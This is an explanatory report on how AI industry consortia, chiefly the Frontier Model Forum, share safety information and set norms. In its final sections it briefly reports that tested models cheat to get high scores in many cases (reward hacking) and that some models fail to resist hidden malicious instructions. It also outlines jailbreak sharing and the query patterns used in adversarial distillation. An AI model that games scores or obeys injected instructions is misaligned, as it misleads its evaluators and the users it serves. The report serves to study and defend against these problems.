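# Industry consortia for AI safety: how they track emerging risks and update shared norms

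## What is an AI safety consortium, and why would competitors join one?

An AI safety consortium is a standing body through which several organisations work on a shared safety problem while each remains independent. Its core members are usually frontier developers, companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of ability and compete with one another for customers, researchers and investment. The best-known example is the Frontier Model Forum, to which several of the largest belong. Chemical makers, nuclear operators, foresters and bankers built joint bodies long before AI developers did, to deal with dangers that no single firm could handle alone. Most of the theory about why competitors cooperate comes from studies of those industries.

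A consortium can do three jobs. It can notice emerging risks, meaning dangers that are new, newly noticed or growing, and that existing practice does not yet cover. It can set shared norms, the practices members expect of each other, and revise them when the risks change. It can also make sure members follow those norms. These jobs require different powers. Noticing a risk takes trust and a list of contacts, while enforcing norms takes inspectors and a way to penalize firms that break them.

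### Five kinds of joint body

People use "consortium" loosely for at least five kinds of organisation, which differ most in what they can do to a member that misbehaves.

| Form | What it does | The worst it can do to a member |
|---|---|---|
| Trade association | Lobbies and speaks for an industry; sometimes runs a code of conduct | Expel it |
| Formal standards organisation | Writes technical or management standards by a fixed procedure of drafting and voting | Very little; an outside auditor may withdraw the firm's certificate |
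| Information-sharing centre | Gathers reports of threats and failures from members and passes them round | Cut off its access |
| Self-regulatory organisation | Sets rules for its own industry and enforces them | Fine it, suspend it or, where the law allows, bar it from the trade |
| Multi-stakeholder body | Gives civil society, academics or governments a formal place beside companies | Withdraw its label or its seat |

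Real organisations can fit more than one of these categories. The American Chemistry Council is a trade association, but since 1990 it has required every member to take part in Responsible Care, a safety and environmental code. The Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil is a multi-stakeholder body whose founders include the World Wildlife Fund and Unilever, and a company can belong to it without having its own practices certified. We may therefore learn very little about what a firm does from its consortium membership alone.

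The right-hand column lists few real punishments, partly because of the law. Barnett and King (2008) point out in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that antitrust rules in many industries forbid a central body to control or sanction its member firms. Most self-regulation therefore relies on peer pressure. Bodies that can do more tend to have government backing. For example, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which polices American stockbrokers under federal supervision, can fine them and bar them from the business.

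### What a firm gains by joining

Outsiders often cannot tell a careful firm from a careless one, so they judge the whole industry by its worst member. The public standing that all firms in an industry share is called collective reputation. In *Hostages of Each Other*, a study of American nuclear power after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, Rees (1994) quotes the first chairman of the operators' own safety institute: "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." The same thing happens in other industries. Barnett and King cite earlier research finding that General Motors lost more market value from a recall by Ford or Chrysler than the recalling company did.

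Barnett and King treat this shared reputation as a commons, like a fishery that any one boat can ruin for the rest, and they studied it in the American chemical industry. In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Responsible Care began at the end of the decade. Barnett and King examined 92 smaller accidents between 1980 and 2000, each of which killed or injured someone, and measured how far the share prices of other firms with chemical operations strayed from their expected level over the next five days. Before Bhopal, an average accident lowered the share prices of firms in the same line of business by about 0.3%. Between Bhopal and Responsible Care, the drop was about 1.1%. After Responsible Care, it was negligible.

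Fading memories of Bhopal do not seem to explain the change, because time since the disaster had no significant effect when Barnett and King added it to their model. The effects they found are small compared with the ordinary noise of share prices (the models account for 1 to 2% of the movement), but they held up under several different specifications. Anyone who hopes to copy the programme should worry that earlier studies, which Barnett and King accept, showed that participants in Responsible Care did not cut their pollution any faster than other firms. Investors calmed down anyway, perhaps because companies had opened their plants to visitors and answered questions quickly after an accident. A firm that joins to protect its reputation has a reason to look safe, but only some of the steps that make it look safe also make it safer.

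Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, thinks this argument about reputation applies to AI disasters but much less to everyday faults. Customers can see when a chatbot invents facts, and public benchmarks rank the products, so each company's errors damage its own reputation. But a rare catastrophe would cause a backlash against every developer, as Three Mile Island did against every American reactor owner. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, argues for compulsory insurance, but the argument about reputation does not depend on that remedy.

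Firms also join to learn from each other's mistakes. Safety research is expensive up front and its results leak to rivals, so companies working alone will do too little of it. Pooling the work spreads the cost. In *Green Clubs*, a review of research on voluntary environmental programmes, Potoski and Prakash (2013) note that small firms in particular may break a norm because they lack the staff or knowledge to meet it. Showing such a firm how a competitor solved the problem may help much more than punishing it.

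Even developers with the best of motives have reason to share information. Each must judge whether a new model is safe to release, and any of them can make an honest mistake. The more developers there are, the more likely it is that one will misjudge and release a dangerous model. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. A company that hears its rivals' doubts before it acts has some protection against its own mistakes. Trout sees the Frontier Model Forum as an early form of such an arrangement, with a very long way to go.

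The wish to avoid regulation matters too. An industry that appears to be governing itself can argue that it needs no new law, and some scholars hold that this is the main purpose of voluntary programmes. Potoski and Prakash find this plausible for programmes run by trade associations, but it cannot explain why campaign groups that distrust companies set up their own. They add that a programme created to prevent legislation can become a serious one, and that its effect on behaviour matters most. That seems like the right test of success, but motive still helps predict whether a firm will stay committed, because one that joined out of fear of a law may lose interest when the threat recedes.

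Firms expect someone to write rules for their industry, and they would rather it be someone sympathetic to their interests. When campaign groups sponsored the Forest Stewardship Council, whose label requires a range of sustainable forestry practices, the American paper industry responded with a rival label. Early influence also lasts, because provisions are hard to remove once they are in a standard. At the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a new or amended standard needs approval from two-thirds of the members that took part in drafting it and three-quarters of all members voting.

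Large firms usually take the lead because they have the most to lose from a damaged common reputation, while small firms fear obligations that are harder for them to meet. The leaders may then run the body for their own benefit. Yue, Luo and Ingram (2013), in *The Failure of Private Regulation*, studied the New York Clearing House Association, through which Manhattan's commercial banks governed their own market from 1853 to 1913, and concluded that control by a powerful elite limited its ability to keep order.

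### Why agreement is not enough

The most common reason for holding back is free-riding, which means benefiting from others' safety efforts without contributing. In a hypothetical example, six firms can each adopt a safeguard. Adopting it costs a firm 10 and gives each of the six firms, including the adopter, a benefit of 4, because preventing an accident at one firm spares them all some public anger.

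A firm that adopts alone pays 10, gets back 4 and ends up 6 worse off, so no firm moves first. If all six adopt, each gets back 6 × 4 = 24, pays 10 and ends up 14 better off. The case for an agreement is this total gain of 84, which no firm could achieve alone. The trouble arises when one firm decides what to do given what the other five are doing.

| Number of other firms that adopt | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
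|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result for a firm that adopts | −6 | −2 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 14 |
| Result for a firm that does not | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |

Each number in the bottom row is 6 higher than the one above it, so a firm does better by staying out whatever the others do. Signing an agreement doesn't change these numbers. A firm still does best by breaking the agreement while the other five keep it, which gets it 20 instead of 14.

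Smaller agreements can be more stable. When three firms adopt, each gains 2. If one leaves, the remaining two each lose 2, so they have every reason to stop as well, and the firm that left ends up with nothing. By contrast, if one firm leaves a group of six, the other five still gain 10 each by continuing, and the firm that left keeps its 20. But an agreement among three firms yields a total of only 42 out of a possible 84, and most of that goes to the three firms that never joined.

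A penalty above 6 makes adoption the better choice if the consortium catches every cheat. If it catches only half of them, the penalty has to exceed 12. A consortium with weak inspection therefore needs heavy penalties, and few of the bodies described above can impose them.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, three authors then at OpenAI, set out the same problem for two AI developers. Each can cooperate, by keeping its investment in safety at an acceptable level, or defect, by letting it slip in order to move faster. Let *p* be the chance, in one developer's estimation, that the other will cooperate. Cooperating makes sense when

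*p·a* + (1 − *p*)*·b* > *p·c* + (1 − *p*)*·d*

where *a* is the developer's payoff if both cooperate, *b* its payoff if it cooperates alone, *c* its payoff if it defects while the other cooperates, and *d* its payoff if both defect. Five things make cooperation more attractive: more trust (a higher *p*), a bigger gain from mutual cooperation, a smaller loss from cooperating alone, a smaller prize for cheating, and a worse outcome when everyone cheats.

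Trust alone doesn't give the six firms a reason to adopt, because a firm gains 6 by defecting at any value of *p*. Trust can matter if the payoffs change. Suppose insurers offer each firm a discount worth 8, but only if all six adopt. Each firm now gets 22 if everyone adopts, compared with 20 if it alone defects. A firm that expects the other five either all to adopt or all to refuse should adopt if it is more than 75% confident that they will adopt. Below that, it should stay out, even though it would prefer that everyone join. A consortium could raise a firm's confidence above that threshold by letting members see what the others are doing, without punishing anyone.

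Real competition also runs over many rounds. Askell and colleagues argue that single-round payoff tables are therefore too pessimistic, because firms have reason to cooperate early to build trust and avoid retaliation. That reason is weaker when AI progresses very fast, because a developer that expects to pull decisively ahead has less to fear from what its rivals do next. Askell and colleagues also acknowledge other weaknesses in their argument. Coming first may be worth less in AI than people suppose, in which case there is less of a race to restrain. Companies can underinvest in safety without realising it. And if an agreement is vague, nobody can say with confidence who has broken it, which is a serious problem while experts still disagree about how to measure a model's safety.

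### Voluntary programmes as clubs

A consortium can change the payoffs by giving members something that outsiders cannot have. Economists call this a club good. Many people can use it at once, as with a golf course or a toll bridge, but the owner can turn away anyone who has not paid. Potoski and Prakash apply the idea to voluntary programmes. Members' main expense is doing something that benefits everybody, such as polluting less. In return, they alone may use the programme's good name. A firm could cut its pollution on its own and announce the fact, but customers and regulators have less reason to believe a promise that the firm can quietly drop.

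Whether the name is worth having depends on how much the programme demands and on what Potoski and Prakash call its "swords" (outside audits, public disclosure and sanctions). Strict demands make the name more credible but drive firms away. More firms join a lax programme, but it changes little. Coglianese and Nash, in *Government Clubs*, examine the same tension in programmes run by the US Environmental Protection Agency, so sponsorship by a regulator does not remove it.

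Audits appear to help. ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, requires them. Potoski and Prakash studied about 3,700 American facilities for *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* and found that joining ISO 14001 improved compliance with government regulations. Responsible Care began without outside certification, and researchers found no effect on its members' environmental performance. This contrast is what the theory would predict, but the two programmes differ in many other ways, so it doesn't prove that audits made the difference.

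The theory doesn't fully explain share prices in the chemical industry, though. If only members benefited from joining, an accident at another firm should have hurt their share prices less than those of non-members. Barnett and King found no such difference. Accidents at member firms did less damage to the rest of the industry, but this protected non-members as much as members, which may be why the trade association made the code compulsory for its members. Firms will be similarly tempted to benefit from an AI consortium without joining it, unless customers, insurers or governments treat members differently from non-members.

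### Secrecy and liability

A company willing to pay its full share of the costs may still be reluctant to share information. A useful account of how a model failed can reveal how the company built and tested it, or give attackers a method that works. The company also gives up an advantage if its rivals listen and share nothing in return.

Lawyers also object, because a written warning to a competitor is evidence that the sender knew of the danger. In an example from the nuclear industry, Trout recounts that when the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging details about the operator's practices and the manufacturer's quality control began to come out, and the two sides abruptly settled under pressure from other plant owners. Those owners were protecting their shared reputation, but the settlement also cut off a source of information about what had gone wrong.

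## Which bodies exist, who belongs to them and who decides?

Despite these worries, most of the largest AI companies now belong to several joint bodies at once. The table compares six of them.

| Body and founding year | Members | Who pays and who decides | Main output | What a member must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum (2023) | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI | Members pay dues, and each appoints one director | Guidance on the most severe risks; a private channel for safety information | Show a safety record, take part, and pay for at least three years |
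| Partnership on AI (2016) | More than 100 companies, campaign groups, universities and media organisations | Companies and philanthropies each give about half the money; companies and non-profits hold equal numbers of board seats | Guidance on AI-generated media, AI at work and the documentation of models | Win the board's approval; companies also make a yearly contribution |
| MLCommons (2020) | More than 125 companies, academics and researchers | Companies pay dues, which buy large firms a vote | Benchmarks and datasets, some of them for safety | Pay dues, unless it is an academic, an individual or a small start-up |
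| Coalition for Secure AI (2024) | Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and other technology firms | Sponsors pay and sit on the governing board | Security guidance and open-source tools | Pay a sponsorship fee; outsiders may contribute work without one |
| Consortium of the US standards institute, NIST (2024) | More than 200 companies, universities and civil society groups at its launch | A government agency runs it | Advice on government guidelines for testing AI | Sign a research agreement |
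| China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (2017) | Chinese companies, universities and research institutes | A research institute under the industry ministry runs its secretariat | Standards, tests and a set of safety commitments | Signing the safety commitments is optional |

### A board of competitors

The Frontier Model Forum has the fewest members and the narrowest purpose. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. It focuses on large-scale dangers to public safety, mainly cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

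An applicant to the Frontier Model Forum must show that it can build frontier models or deploy them at scale. According to the Forum's *Membership* page, it must also publish guidelines for assessing and reducing its models' risks, have a review process that could delay or stop a release, and support outside research, including third-party evaluations. No other body in the table requires as much of applicants. But the published criteria don't require members to follow guidance the Forum later issues, and they include no procedure for checking that a member's review process still works.

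Each voting member of the Frontier Model Forum appoints one director, according to the Forum's tax filing for the year to June 2024, which Siviq has republished. Directors from the companies spent about an hour a week on the role. The Forum classed four of its five voting directors as independent, which for American tax purposes means roughly that the organisation itself does not pay them. Those four worked for Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. By the time of the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), the board had six company directors, at least four of whom worked in policy or public affairs. The technical experts sit in the working groups.

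The founders of the Frontier Model Forum promised in its *Our purpose* statement that an Advisory Board, with members from a range of backgrounds, would help guide its strategy. The governance description in the Forum's *Our mission* statement now mentions only an executive director and a board of company representatives.

Members' fees pay for the Forum's work. The Forum reported revenue of $2 million for its 2024 financial year and $3 million for 2025, when the average was $500,000 for each of its six members. In the year to June 2024 it spent about $1 million, a fifth of it on lawyers, and it hired no one besides the executive director until March 2024. Research grants come from a separate $12 million AI Safety Fund, to which the four founding companies and several philanthropists contributed. The non-profit Meridian Institute ran the fund until it announced in June 2025 that it was closing,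 and the Forum has managed the money directly since then.

Six companies with the same kind of technology can agree faster than a hundred organisations with different interests, and their lawyers may let them share information with each other that they would not share with a larger group. All six members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share safety information in March 2025. The Forum also published 18 issue briefs and five technical reports between October 2023 and July 2026.

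The Forum's weak point is disciplining its members. Only fellow members can punish a careless company, and they might face punishment themselves one day. Expelling a member would also cost the Forum about a sixth of its income, if all members pay equal dues. No board member is responsible for asking the companies to do more than they want to.

Outsiders can comment on the Frontier Model Forum's work. In November 2026, the Forum released a method for rating jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) likened it to the standard scoring system for software flaws. The Forum invited public feedback until 21 December in *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*. It will review the feedback "in consultation with our members", so the companies decide what to do about any criticism.

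The Forum also has a rule against lobbying, which separates it from an ordinary trade association. It may still inform lawmakers, and its executive director, Chris Meserole, testified to a congressional subcommittee in June 2026. He said he would not advocate particular policies.

### Seats for outsiders

Partnership on AI was an earlier and much broader attempt. Its first backers were Apple, Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft, but its bylaws require as many directors from non-profits as from companies. Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance* explains that the board approves the overall research strategy and admits new partners but does not decide the findings of individual projects. This is meant to stop a company from using its board seat to suppress an unwelcome conclusion.

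Partnership on AI also has mixed funding. Companies supplied 53% of revenue and philanthropies 47%, according to its *PAI annual report 2025* (2026), and the companies' main donations go to general running costs rather than to projects of their choosing. If every company left, the Partnership would therefore keep about half its budget, whereas the Forum would have nothing left. But a charity that depends on philanthropies may shift towards their priorities instead. Much of the Partnership's recent work concerns AI-generated media, workers and the use of AI inside businesses, and little of it concerns the catastrophic risks that the Forum focuses on.

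It is harder to tell whether outsiders with board seats can change what companies do, and the best-known test went badly. Access Now, an international digital rights group, joined the Partnership on AI in 2019. In *We just became a member of the Partnership on AI*, the group said it hoped to help "create and enforce accountability mechanisms" for harms to human rights. It resigned on 13 October 2020, after about a year.

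In its resignation letter, Access Now complained that civil society had an "increasingly smaller role" in the Partnership. It had found no sign that membership changed companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically. It also objected to the Partnership's publications, which had to accommodate members with radically different views. Access Now wanted outright bans on some technologies, including facial recognition for mass surveillance, and concluded that the Partnership would never support them.

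Terah Lyons, then the Partnership's executive director, replied that changing an industry takes time and that the Partnership had been running programmes for only two years. In VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020), she pointed to Facebook's and Microsoft's part in a deepfake detection contest overseen by the Partnership. She also thought its work on fairness and transparency had influenced how companies handled those problems internally, but she would not name the companies. On facial recognition, she said the Partnership decides case by case whether taking a position would do any good.

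The failure to win a ban is weak evidence against the Partnership. Amazon and Microsoft, both members, were among the best-known sellers of facial recognition, and a body that seeks consensus among its members was unlikely to condemn one of their products. The complaint about consultation is more serious, because the Partnership's purpose was to bring companies and their critics together. Lyons's reply does not really answer it, because a large company gives up very little by joining a contest and nobody can check a claim about unnamed firms.

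Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales of facial recognition to American police in June 2020, during the largest protests in the country's history. At the time, the American Civil Liberties Union and other members of the Partnership were campaigning for bans in cities, state legislatures and Congress. Lyons did not include the suspensions among her examples. Campaigners seem to have changed company conduct through pressure outside the Partnership, even though some of them were members.

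The Partnership has somewhat better evidence now. By 2025, 18 organisations, including Google, had submitted case studies of how they applied its guidance on AI-generated media. The organisations wrote these themselves, so the case studies prove only that they were willing to describe their practices in public, but that is more than Lyons could show in 2020. Several of the fiercest critics have left. Amnesty International, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Human Rights Watch were partners in 2020 but are not on the 2025 list. They may have left for different reasons, and the American Civil Liberties Union is still a partner.

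The resignation six years ago exposed a limit in the Partnership's design. Equal seats gave non-profits an equal say over the Partnership, but the Partnership had no power over Amazon. One resignation can't settle whether outside members make a difference.

### Open membership and government sponsors

According to MLCommons' *Our Members*, MLCommons is open to companies, academics, non-profits, governments and individuals, and membership is free for academics, individuals and small start-ups. Until June 2025, when the price went up, a company with 500 or more employees paid a $90,000 joining fee plus $90,000 a year. A company's dues buy voting rights and full access to the working groups, one of which has been building safety benchmarks since November 2023.

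The Coalition for Secure AI is similarly open to contributors, although sponsors govern it. Google and other technology firms launched it in July 2024 under OASIS Open, an established standards organisation. It works mainly on protecting AI systems from attackers, for example by making it harder to tamper with the software and data that go into a model. The harm that people could do by misusing a well-protected model is largely outside its scope.

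Open membership helps a body write standards that many firms will use, and keeps a few large companies from easily writing them for their own convenience. It also limits what members will share, because no sensible company would tell 125 other members, some of which it has never dealt with, how to get weapons advice out of its model. Open bodies therefore produce material that is safe to publish, such as benchmarks and security guidance, while the most sensitive warnings stay within smaller groups.

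Governments back the other two bodies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's measurement and standards agency, set up its consortium in February 2024 to support a new AI Safety Institute. The Frontier Model Forum was a founding member, according to its *Publications* list. In 2025, the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It is unclear what the consortium does today, and it no longer seems to be the government's main way of learning about new models.

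Direct agreements with individual developers now matter more. In May 2026, according to AI Law Wiki (2026), Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI agreed to give the centre early access to their frontier models. OpenAI and Anthropic had already done so. Officials can therefore examine each model before its release without needing 200 organisations to agree. However, developers don't learn through these agreements what the government found in each other's models.

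China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance is closer to the state than any of the American bodies. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, runs its secretariat. Seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed the alliance's AI Safety Commitments in December 2024. They promised to manage risks throughout a model's life, test models for dangerous weaknesses, protect data, be more open about their safety measures and support research on frontier risks. The commitments are voluntary, but companies might hesitate to break them because the alliance is so close to their regulators.

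### Who is outside?

In July 2026, TechCentral described xAI as the only major frontier lab outside the Forum. It has probably not joined since. The Forum announced the arrival of Amazon and Meta in 2024, and its list of news includes no new member after them. When it released its jailbreak ratings in November 2026, executives from five companies offered supporting statements, and none of them worked for xAI. (Nobody from Meta did either, so the absence of a statement proves little by itself.)

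The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), published in May, names the same six members and says that the Forum is working to extend information sharing to other frontier companies. Until it does, xAI can warn the American government about a danger through its testing agreement, but it is not part of the channel that its main American competitors use to warn each other. Neither xAI nor Anthropic belongs to Partnership on AI.

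TechCentral's description of xAI holds only if Chinese developers are excluded. The Forum defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, so a developer a few months behind the leaders could qualify on ability. DeepSeek and Zhipu are approaching that level, according to TechCentral, and may already have reached it. The Forum has no Chinese members, and Partnership on AI lists no Chinese developer among its partners.

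Politics explains much of this. The Forum's members see Chinese developers partly as a threat to manage together. In April 2026, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies were using the Forum to share information about unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. They have a safety reason to do so, according to Meserole (2026) in *The AI Security Landscape*, because distillation can transfer a model's abilities without its safeguards. They also have a commercial reason, since American officials believe the practice costs Silicon Valley's labs billions of dollars in profit each year. This work makes it awkward to ask a Chinese company to share sensitive information with the Forum while the Forum is collecting evidence against it.

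American law also limits participation. Companies on the Commerce Department's trade blacklist may join MLCommons but can take part only in its open projects, according to MLCommons' *Get Involved*. The department added Huawei to the list in 2019 and Zhipu in 2025.

Chinese and Western experts still work together in looser settings. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, had contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax and Tencent, as well as from British and French organisations, but none from DeepSeek, Moonshot or Zhipu. The report explicitly does not represent the position of any contributor's employer, so it binds nobody, but it suggests that some of China's largest developers will at least discuss these risks with foreigners. Ant Group has gone further on a less sensitive subject by joining the Agentic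 AI Foundation (2026), which develops open standards for AI agents and had 305 members by October. Neither arrangement gives Chinese developers a way to warn American ones about dangers they find.

Developers of open-weight models are another partial gap. They publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download and run it. Meta and OpenAI have released such models, so openness alone does not keep a company out of the Forum. But most Chinese models are open-weight, so the two gaps overlap. Open developers have their own organisation, the AI Alliance, made up of a research charity and a fee-based industry association. According to AI Alliance's *About AIA*, the association works on standards and research but also advocates for open-source AI. That advocacy may make it reluctant to judge whether a particular model is too dangerous to release.

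Consortium membership is a poor guide to how a given model will behave. In December 2026, the safety company Gray Swan published independent tests of leading models, which iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* summarised. One test measured how often a model cheats to get a high score. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Moonshot and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) were among the worst. But Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of cases, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7, even though Google helped to found the Forum. Newer Google models did best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they process, while an open Nvidia model failed to resist them 94.3% of the time.

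### Why one missing developer matters

A consortium that covers most of the AI industry may still leave a serious risk of catastrophe, because a single release by a developer outside it could cause one. Many other industrial hazards shrink substantially when most of an industry takes part. For example, if factories producing 80% of an industry's pollution halve their emissions, the air gets much cleaner even if the other factories change nothing.

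Suppose ten developers each have an independent 2% chance per year of releasing a model that enables a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster in a year is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. The table gives this chance if some of the developers form a consortium that makes its members safer.

| What the consortium achieves | Chance of at least one disaster in a year |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.3% |
| Six members halve their own risk | 13.2% |
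| All ten developers join and halve their risk | 9.6% |
| Six members eliminate their own risk entirely | 7.8% |

These numbers are invented to illustrate the pattern. Even if all six members were perfectly safe, the four outsiders would still leave a risk of nearly 8%. A modest improvement by all ten would reduce the risk almost as much as perfection among the six, and is surely easier to achieve. Broad coverage matters even more if the outsiders are more dangerous than average, as firms that avoid scrutiny may be.

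In practice, risks are not independent across developers, because developers use similar methods. A flaw that one of them discovers may exist in everyone's models, so a warning shared only among members leaves other developers exposed to a problem that somebody has already solved. However, members' caution may spread to outsiders, who can read the Forum's public guidance and copy it.

Open weights make late warnings much less useful. A company that runs its model on its own servers can add a safeguard after a rival reports a problem. Once a developer has published the weights, it cannot recall the copies, so it needs to hear about the danger before release. Chinese open-weight developers are currently among the least likely to get such warnings from the Forum's members.

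Admitting every developer would make it harder for the Forum to keep secrets, and might require it to lower its entry conditions to attract companies that have stayed away. But a developer can benefit from a warning without having a vote on the board or knowing every detail of a rival's model. The Forum says it wants to distribute safety tools beyond its members, which could reach some of these companies sooner than a change in membership would.

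## How do AI companies learn of new risks through a consortium?

A developer that relies only on its own tests will miss dangers that its competitors have already found. In a hypothetical example, six firms have models with the same flaw, and each firm has a 20% chance of finding it in any month. A firm working alone would take five months on average. If the six search independently and share every finding, the chance that at least one of them finds the flaw within a month is 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74%, and the average wait falls to about six weeks.

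Real firms would gain less than this because they keep some findings to themselves and tend to overlook the same risks, since they test in similar ways. The table gives rough estimates of how much each problem reduces the gain.

| Situation | Chance that a given firm knows about the flaw after a month |
|---|---|
| The firm works alone | 20% |
| Six firms search independently and share everything | 74% |
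| Six firms share only half of what they find | 53% |
| Six firms share everything, but their tests cannot detect half of all flaws | 48% |
| Six firms have both problems | 40% |

In the third row, a firm stays unaware of the flaw only if it doesn't find it itself (a probability of 0.8) and hears nothing from any of the other five firms (0.9 for each). Its chance of learning of the flaw is therefore 1 − 0.8 × 0.9⁵, or about 53%. In the last two rows, each firm has a 40% chance of finding a flaw that its tests can detect, so its overall chance of finding a flaw alone is still 20%.

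Even with both problems, sharing doubles a company's chance of learning about the flaw. Trust and legal protection may make companies more willing to share what they know. But more sharing won't reveal a flaw that none of their tests can detect, so that problem needs a different remedy.

### The path of a warning

The main channel between American developers is the agreement that all six members of the Frontier Model Forum signed in March 2025. The members' lawyers and technical experts had spent about a year settling its scope and legal protections, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Before that, the Forum had tried out briefings based on what members had already published, such as Anthropic's work on jailbreaks and OpenAI's reports on misuse. The agreement lets members exchange findings that they would not publish. It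 covers three kinds of information:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that undermine a model's safety, security or intended function. Examples include jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the material a model learns from.
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Members can share who is attacking and how.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons, serious cyberattacks or a model's capacity to act on its own.

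The scope is deliberately narrow. A model that discriminates between job applicants, for example, would normally fall outside it.

A member company may learn of a new jailbreak, such as one that gets a model to help someone grow a dangerous virus, from a tester or from its customers' conversations. The tester may work for the company, for a contractor or independently. Companies miss some misuse, and they can't tell other members about attacks they haven't detected. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the leading American developers monitor and report misuse "with mixed success", partly because stricter controls make their products harder to use.

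The company then decides whether to tell anyone, since sharing is voluntary and none of the Forum's announcements mentions a deadline or a penalty for staying silent. The recipient may not want the warning. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, argues that a company that releases a model after a rival's written warning leaves a record that it knew of the risk. Elon Musk has said that such a company's liability would be "enormous". Ehsan writes for investors and cites no court case, but a cautious lawyer would probably warn of the same problem.

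Before a company shares a finding, its lawyers need to check that the message doesn't reveal trade secrets or break competition law. Some findings raise more unusual legal problems. O'Brien and colleagues (2024) point out in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* that someone who gets a model to work out classified nuclear information could face criminal penalties for receiving or mishandling it, even if they were only testing the model.

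The message itself may also be dangerous. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have sketched three tiers for the results of biological tests, with some information made public, some shared only with trusted experts, and some kept private by the company. The Forum says its members worry partly that details could help an attacker and partly that publicity could draw attention to a possibility few people had considered. In the virus example, the company might announce that it had fixed a jailbreak, give the working prompt to other members, and keep the model's answer private.

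Warnings about new risks should go to the people who can use them. The Frontier Model Forum says its narrow scope brings together the teams at each company that build defences against the risks it covers. It has set up legal and technical systems for sharing information confidentially, though it describes them only in general terms.

Recipients may use what they learn for nine purposes, all of which must serve safety or security, including testing models, strengthening safeguards, detecting attacks, planning for incidents and safety research. A recipient could therefore try a reported jailbreak on its own model and train the model to refuse it, but could not use the same material to make its chatbot more popular. This limit protects the company that shares the information, but it is probably hard to enforce, because engineers cannot forget what a rival's warning taught them about the rival's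 product.

A warning is more useful when its recipients report back. If the jailbreak works on four other models, the first company learns that the weakness probably lies in methods everyone uses, and that fixing its own model won't solve the problem. O'Brien and colleagues cite one example, a family of attacks found by American researchers in 2023 that worked on a broad range of language models. The Forum's published terms don't specify whether recipients must report back.

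### What members shared in the first year

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had "successfully shared" the information that the agreement covers, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. Members also used the channel to develop guidance and test datasets for dual-use prompts, which are questions about biology or cybersecurity that could come from either a legitimate researcher or an attacker. In May, the Forum added that the exchange had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies.

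Neither account includes any figures, so readers can't tell whether there were six warnings or six hundred. Outsiders would learn much more if the Forum published the number of warnings, the usual delay between finding a flaw and sharing it, how many recipients had the same flaw, and how many of them fixed it. Such totals probably wouldn't help an attacker. For now, all the evidence of success comes from an organisation that the companies fund and govern.

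That evidence still has some value, because rivals don't ordinarily give each other collections of jailbreaks or test datasets. But the Forum's examples are mostly about vulnerabilities and defences. It gave no example of a company telling its rivals that an unreleased model had an alarming new ability, which would be the most valuable early warning and also the most commercially revealing.

### Was the sharing about model copying for safety or for profit?

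In the best-documented use of the channel, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have worked together against unauthorised distillation, the copying of a model through its outputs. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) revealed the effort in April 2026, relying on unnamed sources. OpenAI confirmed its own part, according to Hindustan Times, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

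It is hard for one company to spot when someone is copying its model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes methods that include asking a model to write out its reasoning on difficult science problems, criticise someone else's reasoning, or explain how it would grade an answer. A student or a software tester might make any of these requests for good reasons. The main signs of copying are the volume and coordination of requests, which a copier can disguise by using many accounts.

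SecurityBrief Asia reported that Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed its copying with unrelated customer requests. Anthropic built software to recognise the patterns and shared technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud providers and the authorities. A rival can use such indicators to look for the same network among its own customers. Cybersecurity firms have long shared information about attackers in this way.

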